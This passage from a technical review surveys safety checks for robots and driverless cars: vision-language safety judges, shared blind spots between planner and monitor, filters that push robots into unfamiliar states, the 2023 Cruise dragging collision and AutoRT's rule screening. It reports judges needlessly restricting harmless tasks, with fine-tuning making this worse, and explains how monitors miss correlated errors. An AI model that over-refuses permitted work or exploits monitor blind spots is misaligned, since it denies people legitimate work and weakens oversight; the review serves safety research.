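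A decision counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the cause of the risk and proposed a workable next step. Where precautions were needed, it also had to name at least half of those in the reference answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% of single-image cases and 61.5% of longer cases fully correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. The best open model on the longer cases, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, got 26.9% of them fully correct.

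Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response in about 72% of cases, so many of its remaining errors were in the details. When the situation called for a refusal, a question, precautions or a person's involvement, it let the robot simply proceed in only 4.6% of single-image cases and 3.4% of longer ones. It was more often needlessly cautious, restricting the robot in 49.2% of harmless single-image cases and 42.1% of harmless longer ones. Ambiguous reference answers are unlikely to explain much of this. When three experts relabelled a sample without seeing the answers, their majority choice matched the reference in 94.0% of single-image cases and 91.7% of longer ones.

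Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 40,000 similar examples made it more accurate but also more overcautious. Its share of fully correct decisions rose from 13.1% to 27.4% on the longer cases, while the share of harmless tasks it restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. It also handed 55.6% of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7.1%.

These scores show how well the models judge safety under one set of conditions, so they can't show how much performance drops when conditions change. A judge that scored 56% on EmbodiSafety might score the same in familiar scenes, or it might score 90%. Comparing the single-image cases with the longer ones wouldn't measure the drop either, because they involve different tasks and choices. The benchmark also has no real images for comparison, since every scene was made with video generation.

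One test suggests where a shift might do harm. When Cui and colleagues removed the images and left only the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol still made fully correct decisions in 32.3% of single-image cases, compared with 50.3% with the images. Much of its score therefore depended on the text and on general expectations about such tasks. Those expectations will often be right, but a model relying on them alone would miss a power strip that somebody has slid under the plant.

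### When the planner and the judge make the same mistake

A judge is most useful when it recognises hazards that the planner misses, but if both models were trained on similar data, they may miss the same ones. Kim and colleagues therefore want the check to share no parameters or training objectives with the models it monitors, and as little pretraining and safety data as possible. They concede that this independence is hard to ensure when the check is itself a foundation model, because models from different companies can share training data and design choices. They call for ways to measure the dependence.

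Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much it matters. Suppose that, among hazardous situations, the planner goes ahead in a share $p_1$ and the judge would approve in a share $p_2$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between these errors, both occur together in a share

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

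If a planner goes ahead in 10% of hazardous situations and a judge misses 20% of hazards, 2% of hazardous situations get past both when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.36 between the errors, 6.3% do. In the correlated case, the judge misses 63% of the hazardous steps this planner proposes, although its miss rate on hazards in general is still 20%. Testing the judge on a standard set of hazards would not reveal this. The planner's mistakes are not a random sample of hazards, so attaching the judge to a planner in effect shifts the distribution of hazards it must assess.

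The value of 0.36 comes from tests on text. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open language models judge true and false statements, and used simple probes to read the verdicts from the models' activations. The average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the robot example, lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce the joint misses from 6.3% to 5.1%. Keeping it at 0.36 but halving the judge's miss rate to 10% would reduce them to 4.2%, so a more accurate judge from the same family could be the better choice.

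Pairs of models from different families accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind of probe, the different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Using a judge from a different company is a reasonable precaution, but this evidence suggests it is a weak one.

More accurate models do not necessarily make independent errors either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even between models from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from wrong answers that would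 tempt anybody, but the effect on a judge is the same whatever the cause. When the researchers used one model to grade another, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Robot judges also rely on images, where there is less evidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) scored how much models' answers depend on an image by blurring part of it. Across three sets of questions, two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.51 if the models were from the same family and 0.37 if they were from different families. In the pairs examined in detail, the two models were most often wrong together on images that had little effect on either model's answers. This is closer to the example of the plant and the power strip, but the models were answering questions about pictures, and none of these studies measured a robot's planner and judge together.

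EMBGuard's training data could give it the same blind spots as the planner it judges. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the scenarios and filtered the images, so hazards that GPT-5.1 cannot recognise will be scarce in both the training data and the generated test set. If the planner is also built on GPT-5.1, EMBGuard will have trained least on the hazards that the planner is most likely to miss. People chose the real scenes, so those scenes are better for detecting this problem.

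A team could measure the dependence directly by collecting hazardous steps that its own planner has proposed and comparing the judge's miss rate on those with its rate on other hazards. People would have to find and label the steps. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that takes less work because nobody needs to know the right answers. It gives both models each statement and its opposite. If the planner and the judge both accept that watering the plant is safe and also that it is dangerous, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. It cannot expose shared errors when both models consistently give the wrong answer. They also trained a detector to find shared errors, which had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64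 to 0.66 on new ones.

Training the planner and the safety judge independently would not be enough if both use the same camera. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that EMBGuard will miss a lit stove outside the picture. Any other model that receives only that picture will miss it too. Kim and colleagues suggest adding sensors to cross-check what the robot perceives. A heat sensor near the stove measures only heat, but it is unlikely to fail in the same cases as a vision-language planner.

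## Interventions that take the robot into unfamiliar states

Even a correct intervention can make a robot's next decisions worse. When a safety check replaces an action, it can take the robot to a state that the policy has no examples of, because people usually record training demonstrations without such a check running.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, had a robot arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. With a filter that pushes the arm away from the person, one trip round the loop looks like this:

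1. The person reaches across the arm's path, and the filter replaces the policy's action with one that moves the arm aside.
2. The arm reaches a position that no demonstration passed through.
3. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next action is more likely to be a bad one.
4. The filter has to judge that action, in a situation that would hardly have come up without the filter.

The robot completed the task in 43% of rollouts with this filter. It completed 77% without any filter, though it broke the safety limits in every one. A filter that only slowed or stopped the arm along its planned path gave the best result, 80% completion with no violations. The policy received camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the arm did not make the inputs unfamiliar. Braking does not help if a stationary object blocks the path, a case that Römer and colleagues leave to future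 work.

The fourth step did little harm here because both filters calculated distances from measured positions, which works equally well anywhere on the table. Learned checks lack this protection, and Mahato and Ren's probe, for instance, became worse at ranking steps once its own warnings triggered dummy actions. The loop can also stall the robot, as happened when UNISafe's fallback policy kept taking over under changed conditions.

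The effects of the third and fourth steps multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in familiar states the policy proposes a hazardous action on 2% of steps and the check misses 5% of those, so hazardous actions get through on 0.1% of steps. If both figures rise to 20% in unfamiliar states, hazardous actions get through on 4% of steps there. For a robot that spends a tenth of its time in unfamiliar states, the overall rate is about 0.5%, five times what engineers would measure in familiar states alone.

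### Demonstrations that take different routes

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, let the filter push the arm off its path and change the demonstrations instead. Their filter encloses the gripper and the obstacle in ellipsoids and makes the smallest change to each action that keeps the two apart. Each changed action leads to a different next state, so the states the robot visits with the filter on, $p_{\mathbb{S}}$, differ from those in ordinary demonstrations, $p_0$. The policy has to be competent in $p_{\mathbb{S}}$.

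Let $p_\nu$ be the states in an additional set of varied demonstrations. These bring the training data closer to what the robot will meet if

$$\text{TV}(p_\nu, p_{\mathbb{S}}) < \text{TV}(p_0, p_{\mathbb{S}}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The proof is short. If a share $\beta$ of the data is varied, the distance from the mixture to $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ is at most $(1-\beta)\,\text{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb{S}})+\beta\,\text{TV}(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb{S}})$. With distances of 0.8 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.5 for varied ones, an equal mixture is at most 0.65 away.

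Nobody can check this condition before deployment, because $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ depends on the policy, the filter and the room. The proof also assumes that $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ stays fixed, but a policy trained on new data will move the robot through different states. The evidence for varied demonstrations therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

In those tests, a Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. All the policies shared 50 of these, and the other 150 depended on the policy: they were ordinary, took varied routes with no obstacle in the way, or went around an obstacle on different sides. The table shows how often the robot completed the task in 20 rollouts.

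| Demonstrations and filter | $\pi_{0.5}$, sponge | $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter (always collided) | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Routes round obstacles, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but the policy's ability to do the task fell by an amount that depended on the policy. GR00T did no worse on the sponge task with the filter than without it. Both kinds of varied demonstration beat ordinary ones by at least 20 percentage points when the obstacles had new sizes, shapes or positions.

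Part of this improvement probably comes from needing the filter less. With the filter off, $\pi_{0.5}$ always hit the obstacle in the sponge task after ordinary training, but avoided it in 80% of rollouts after training on varied routes. The completion rates do not show how much of the improvement comes from fewer interventions and how much from better behaviour after an intervention. This distinction matters for judging whether the policy can cope with a filter that intervenes often. With unfamiliar obstacles and no filter, the avoidance rate dropped from 80% to 50%, so the varied demonstrations could not replace the filter.

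### Checking that the robot can still recover

A filter can also avoid leading the robot into states with no good way out. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. SAFTER is an action-level filter because it changes only the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds.

Because a robot can be clear of a pillar but moving too fast to stop in time, SAFTER predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop now. It checks 20 moments over the next four seconds against up to 120 distances from the robot's LiDAR, and requires that the robot end up somewhere it can stay safe. It combines all these conditions into one score using a smooth version of the minimum, and the filter makes the smallest change to its internal command that keeps the score acceptable.

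The policy trained on five maps with round obstacles of one size. The low-shift map kept the training maps' rows but had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium-shift map had narrower passages, and the high-shift map had obstacles of different sizes, one square obstacle, and even narrower passages. Each success rate in simulation comes from 500 attempts per map, and each rate on the two real maps comes from 30 attempts.

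| What the filter checks | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Present safety only | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Recovery, using a numerical solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | – | – |
| Recovery, using SAFTER's formula | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |

The two filters that checked for recovery did far better than the one that checked only present safety. Neither of the two was better on every map, so the advantage seems to come more from the recovery test than from SAFTER's faster way of computing the correction.

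Even with the filter on, the robot fell or hit something in 38.6% of attempts on the high-shift map, compared with 0.3% on the training maps. Cinun and Hu prove that the robot stays safe in a continuous model, but the real filter acts only ten times a second and tests the stopping manoeuvre only at the chosen moments.

Another test suggests that success depends heavily on the policy paired with the filter. SAFTER trains the policy with the filter on, using a learning rule that accounts for how the filter changes each command. When Cinun and Hu trained a policy without accounting for those changes but kept the same filter, success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also trains the policy with the filter it will have at deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides.

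These results concern speeds and distances, but a robot's decisions can also leave it without a safe option. Suppose a robot carries a leaking watering can across a desk covered in electronics. Picking up the can and taking the first step towards the desk were both acceptable, but halfway across, the can will drip on something whether the robot continues, turns back or stops. A check that evaluates each step separately would have approved the whole route up to that point. World-model filters do search for a safe option, but they rely on learned predictions to find one. SAFTER's task is easier because a walking robot can usually just stop, and LiDAR measures whether it has room to.

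### People who change their behaviour

People, unlike a blocked path, react to how the filter changes the robot's behavior. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a delivery robot that gives way late, so most people wait for it to pass. They calibrate a filter on these recordings and switch it on. The robot now stops for anyone who comes near, and after a few weeks people walk straight in front of it. The recordings contain few such encounters, so the calibration no longer applies.

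*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) states the assumption that these interventions break. In its simulation, a car encounters a person crossing the road on foot or on a Segway. The car's safety filter keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities for whether the person is walking or riding and where they are heading, and ignores movements that only an unlikely kind of person would make. Against an opponent trained to cause accidents, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials, compared with 77.7% for a filter that kept no beliefs, and finished far more of its journeys.

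To bound the failure rate, Hu simulated 20,000 encounters, of which 438 ended in failure. These results imply, with very high confidence, that at least 97.34% of encounters from the same distribution are safe. The guarantee requires exchangeability, so Hu assumes that applying the filter does not change the distribution of encounters. All the simulated encounters used the filter, so they include its immediate effect on the opponent. But the simulated opponent followed a fixed policy, whereas a real pedestrian may learn over weeks what the car will do. Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may not hold in that case.

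Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this kind of shift with simulated vehicles that steer around one another. They calibrated a safety margin on runs without one, then switched it on. With three vehicles, 40.4% of positions fell outside the predicted region, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles and a target of 15%, only 0.3% did, and the overcautious vehicle sometimes deadlocked. Engineers therefore can't assume that the old calibration will err on the safe side when a robot becomes more careful.

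The remedy is to collect new runs with the current margin applied, calibrate again, and repeat. The process converges if each change in the margin causes a smaller one in the next round. For example, it converges if widening the margin by 10 centimetres changes the other vehicles' behaviour enough to require another 5, but not if it requires another 12. After four rounds, with the predictor retrained each time, the miss rate was 7.1% with three vehicles and 4.1% with two. A version without retraining also came close to its target with three vehicles, but its margins began to change again in later rounds.

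*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead widens the margin before each policy update, to allow for a reaction up to some limit. With real pedestrians, somebody would have to estimate that limit. Repeated calibration avoids the estimate, but during the first rounds the robot moves among people using a margin that may be wrong.

### Steering back to familiar states

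*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) addresses the loop by choosing interventions that lead the robot back to states where the policy is competent. Its check scores each proposed action by the worst moment predicted later in the rollout. The score combines whether the camera can see the object, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. If the score is negative, the check adjusts the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest, until the score is positive. If ten steps are not enough, it halts.

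This works only if the score has a clear slope in bad states. Ahmed and Begum therefore shape the score so that it peaks at the demonstrated actions and falls off around them. A simpler classifier recognised unsafe steps nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.999, but its score was almost flat in bad states. Following it produced a safe action in only 6.9% of cases, against 100% for TAIL-Safe. The comparison favours TAIL-Safe because it used TAIL-Safe's own score to judge safety, but it shows that a good detector of unsafe steps may be of little use for choosing the next action.

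The training data came from about 500 rollouts per task in a simulated copy of the real scene, and about 40% of them were failures. On a real Franka arm, TAIL-Safe raised success from 25% to 100% at picking up a sweet and from 20% to 100% at moving it to a bowl, with an average of less than one recovery per rollout. The 25% cannot be exact, because the paper reports 50 rollouts per condition and 25% of 50 is 12.5. Even with 50 successes in 50 rollouts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

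The hardware tests moved objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 30 degrees, the same ranges as in the training rollouts. They therefore show that the check can bring the policy back after disturbances within the training ranges. Ahmed and Begum report that the check's predictions become unreliable beyond those ranges, and the score does not adapt during use. The simulated copy also somewhat overestimated success when contact was involved, predicting success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

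The score does not measure hazards around the object. With suitable criteria for pouring, TAIL-Safe might help a robot water a plant more reliably, but a power strip under the plant would not change the score.

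## Evidence from robots in regular service

In a laboratory hardware trial, researchers choose the task, the disturbance and the number of attempts, as Cao and Bansal did when their robot arm threw tomatoes. Farooq and colleagues tested vision-language models on recordings from working robots, which contain unstaged scenes, but the models did not control the robots. In daily service, a check's output affects what the robot does around people who have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the check runs for months while the surroundings and the software change.

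Published measurements from daily service are scarce. The records of Cruise's driverless cars and Google DeepMind's office robots are fairly detailed, but neither compares a check's error rates before and after a change in conditions.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

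The car's collision detection subsystem made the decision to pull over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, this software detects a collision and then determines whether the car pulls over out of traffic or stays where it is. The decision depends on what the car hit, where the impact was and how severe it seems. The subsystem is a decision-level check in that it controls whether the car may move again.

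The most detailed account comes from Cruise (2024), which released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table gives Exponent's times, measured from when the taxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer away |
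| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The subsystem worked out where the impact was from the positions of nearby objects that the car had tracked just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracking therefore put her beside the car, and the subsystem classified the collision as a side impact.

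The car misclassified the frontal impact, which should have triggered an emergency stop, as a side impact, so it looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it did not accept its position and drove on. Correctly classifying the impact or having a correct map would probably have kept the car still. Its failure to recognise the pedestrian as a person made no difference at this point, because the subsystem treated every object as a pedestrian unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large.

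A different check, a monitor for vehicle malfunctions, ended the dragging. It stopped the car because the pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement and made one wheel turn out of step with the others. Without the monitor, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The monitor could not recognise people, but it measured wheel motion, which the accident had changed.

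Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the subsystem. The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed still in the October collision. The filing does not describe the new rule or estimate how often it would leave a car standing in traffic after a minor bump. The frequency of such stops also matters because Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency crews.

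### Distribution shift or a design gap

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar situation. The first lies outside the conditions for which developers approved the system, like a Chinese traffic sign for a car built for Europe. The second lies within those conditions but is poorly covered by the training data, like a European sign that appears in only a few training images. The October collision seems to be of the second kind, because Cruise had permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco, and that work includes encountering pedestrians on city streets at night.

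A rare event may be equally rare in the developers' data, so its rarity alone does not establish a distribution shift. We would also need to know what the data contained. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) gives this information for its own detector, which was meant to predict when a vision system would steer a taxiing aircraft wrongly. The detector missed failures on a runway with yellow lines, and none of the runways in its training data had yellow lines. Nobody outside Cruise can make the same comparison, because redactions hide much of Exponent's description of the subsystem.

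The evidence for a design gap is stronger. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so the parts apparently worked as Cruise had built them to. Koopman argues that this shows the need to look for "functional insufficiencies", which are weaknesses in what a system can do rather than mistakes in its implementation.

The subsystem relied on tracking that had already become intermittent, and it had no adequate fallback. The planning software compared the predicted paths of the other car and the pedestrian with the taxi's own path, but did not account for a possible collision between the two. The taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote operator could assess the scene. Koopman argues that it should have needed a remote operator's approval to move, since it had recently lost track of a pedestrian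 who had probably been hit. These weaknesses would have caused the same trouble on a test track, even one that closely resembled the training data.

The collision is therefore best described as a design gap that a rare scene exposed. Distribution shift may have contributed, but this is unproven. The distinction affects the remedy, because more training examples of people lying in front of cars would help with that scene, while a rule that keeps the car still whenever it has lost track of what it hit would also cover scenes that nobody has thought of.

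The case also fits an observation in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), that failures rarely stay in the part of the system where they begin. A tracking error led to a wrong classification, which combined with a map error to cause the harm. Testing the classifier alone on well-tracked collisions would have revealed neither the tracking error nor the map error.

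### Office robots with written rules

Google DeepMind's AutoRT was an early attempt to screen tasks for a whole fleet of robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) reports that 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings over seven months. This was not quite ordinary service, because the purpose was to collect training data and one person usually supervised three to five robots. But the robots worked in offices, kitchens and cafeterias where people could move around freely.

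A vision-language model described the scene in front of a robot, and a language model proposed tasks. A second call to a language model checked each task against a written "robot constitution" and either assigned it to a suitable control method or rejected it. The rules discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment, and ruled out tasks beyond the robot's abilities, such as those that need two arms.

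To test the screening, people labelled all 259 tasks that the system had proposed in 64 scenes. They judged 31 to be unsafe or infeasible, and the language model had missed 14 of these (45%). With only 31 such tasks, the true miss rate could be from about 30% to 60%. The counts also imply that the model rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, a false-alarm rate of 12%. Screening raised the share of acceptable tasks only from 88% to 93%. All 14 missed tasks were meant for remotely controlled robots, whose human operators refused to do them.

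In five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects or people, Ahn and colleagues told the first model to propose unsafe tasks. With the written rules, the screening model rejected 94% of the unsuitable tasks, compared with 11% without them. But when the first model also had the rules, the screening model caught only 67% of the unsuitable tasks that the first model still proposed (10 of 15, judging by the other counts). The first model had probably already avoided the obvious hazards, so those left were ones that a language model with the same rules was also likely to miss.

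None of these tests compares one building or month with another, so they do not show whether the screening became less reliable in new surroundings. But one of the robots' policies, a VLA called RT-2, succeeded in only 4.7% of 936 attempts. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to scenes and demands unlike those in its training.

Current language models would probably do better than AutoRT's. Later tests of similar judgements, such as Cui and colleagues' EmbodiSafety, use far stronger models, but no robot in these tests acts on the models' answers.

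### Failure predictors in simulated and physical cars

Researchers have been building failure predictors for self-driving cars for years, mostly in simulators. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, introduced an early one called SelfOracle. It reconstructs the camera image and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of low confidence. In 72 simulated drives with changes such as rain, snow or darkness, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

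SelfOracle's 1% false-alarm rate applies to normal driving conditions, so it does not measure how often the predictor would stop a car that was driving well in the rain. Stocco and Tonella have since proposed retraining such predictors using weights based on confidence, in a paper cited by the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026).

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale physical car, driving around an 11-metre indoor track, with a simulated copy. They trained three driving networks separately for the physical and simulated cars. They measured each network's uncertainty by how much its steering predictions varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network.

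In normal conditions, every network drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The steering predictions had similar distributions in the simulator and on the physical car, but uncertainty was higher on the physical car. The difference was large for one network, small for another and negligible for the third. An alarm with a threshold set in the simulator would therefore tend to go off more often on the physical car, and in these laps every extra alarm would have been false.

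Stocco and colleagues then corrupted the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and fog. Of 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, 165 had equally severe outcomes on the physical car and in the simulator, 76 were worse on the car and 44 were worse in the simulator.

They also tested whether uncertainty in the simulator could predict failures on the physical car. The physical car failed in 25 of 86 cases in which the simulated car had succeeded. Flagging the cases with above-median uncertainty caught 21 of the 25 failures but also flagged 21 of the 61 successes. The signal was informative, since flagging half the cases at random would have caught only 12 or 13 failures.

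The paper reports "just 5%" missed severe failures, but that figure is four misses out of all 86 cases. The method missed four of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. These misses matter less when the method only helps engineers choose which physical tests to run, as Stocco and colleagues intended, than they would if it were used as an alarm in a moving car.

A recent follow-up by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, again used a small car. It compared pure simulation, a physical car that received simulated images, a physical car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data, and fully physical driving. Differences in what the sensors recorded affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it responded to commands. The study tested driving systems, not failure predictors, but it suggests that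 a predictor based on camera images is exposed to the more serious part of the gap between simulation and reality.

Other new work was done only in simulation. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) use a forecaster to find near misses and then search for failures around them. Their method exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor. This makes it useful before deployment, but the study does not test an alarm in service. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a monitor that uses signals from throughout the driving software to predict collisions a few seconds ahead, but the monitor still needs validation on real vehicles.

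### What service records leave out

When a check stops an action, no one can find out whether that action was dangerous. Suppose a fleet of household robots attempts 100,000 tasks. The check stops 1,000 of them, and 50 of the other 99,000 end in an accident. The check's miss rate depends on how many of the stopped tasks would also have ended in accidents. If none would have, the check missed all 50 dangerous tasks. If 450 would have, it missed 50 of 500, or 10%. If all 1,000 would have, it missed 50 of 1,050, or just under 5%.

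The false-alarm rate is much less uncertain, because even if every stop was unnecessary, the check flagged only about 1% of the harmless tasks. An operator can therefore report that the check rarely interrupts harmless tasks but still not know whether it prevents accidents.

When a safety check stops a robot, no one sees what the action would have led to, but people can judge the stopped cases separately. The miss rate of AutoRT's screening could be calculated only because people labelled the rejected tasks as well as the accepted ones. A person can often tell from a picture whether a task is unsafe, such as watering a plant above a power strip. It is harder to judge whether a robot arm would have dropped a glass two seconds later.

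Another option is to use a substitute for the outcome. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) counts a driving model as failing when its steering or speed differs too much from a human driver's. This provides labels without requiring crashes, but a model can drive differently from a person and still be safe.

Serious failures are also too rare for easy comparisons. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated from past driving data and simulations that the subsystem could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5% and 39%, so having no such collisions up to October 2023 would have been weak evidence that the subsystem was safe.

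Measuring the effect of a shift would take far more driving. Suppose a change in conditions doubled the rate from one collision per 10 million miles to two. After 100 million miles in each set of conditions, we would expect about 10 collisions before the change and 20 after it, a difference that could still be due to chance. Any software update during that time would make the comparison harder to interpret. Regulators often have to act on much less data. NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after two crash reports, and also identified two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

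Operators also partly control what others learn. After the October collision, Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before its own car hit the pedestrian. Although more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, staff did not mention it in their initial briefings. They relied on a full video to show it, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

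Official forms can also omit the cause. Cruise's recall report on the dragging lists the cause as "not reported", and the detailed explanation comes from Exponent's analysis. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* covers cars that braked unexpectedly and risked being hit from behind, possibly because a check was overcautious. It also lists the cause as "not reported", so readers can't tell from the form whether a check misjudged the road or something simpler went wrong.
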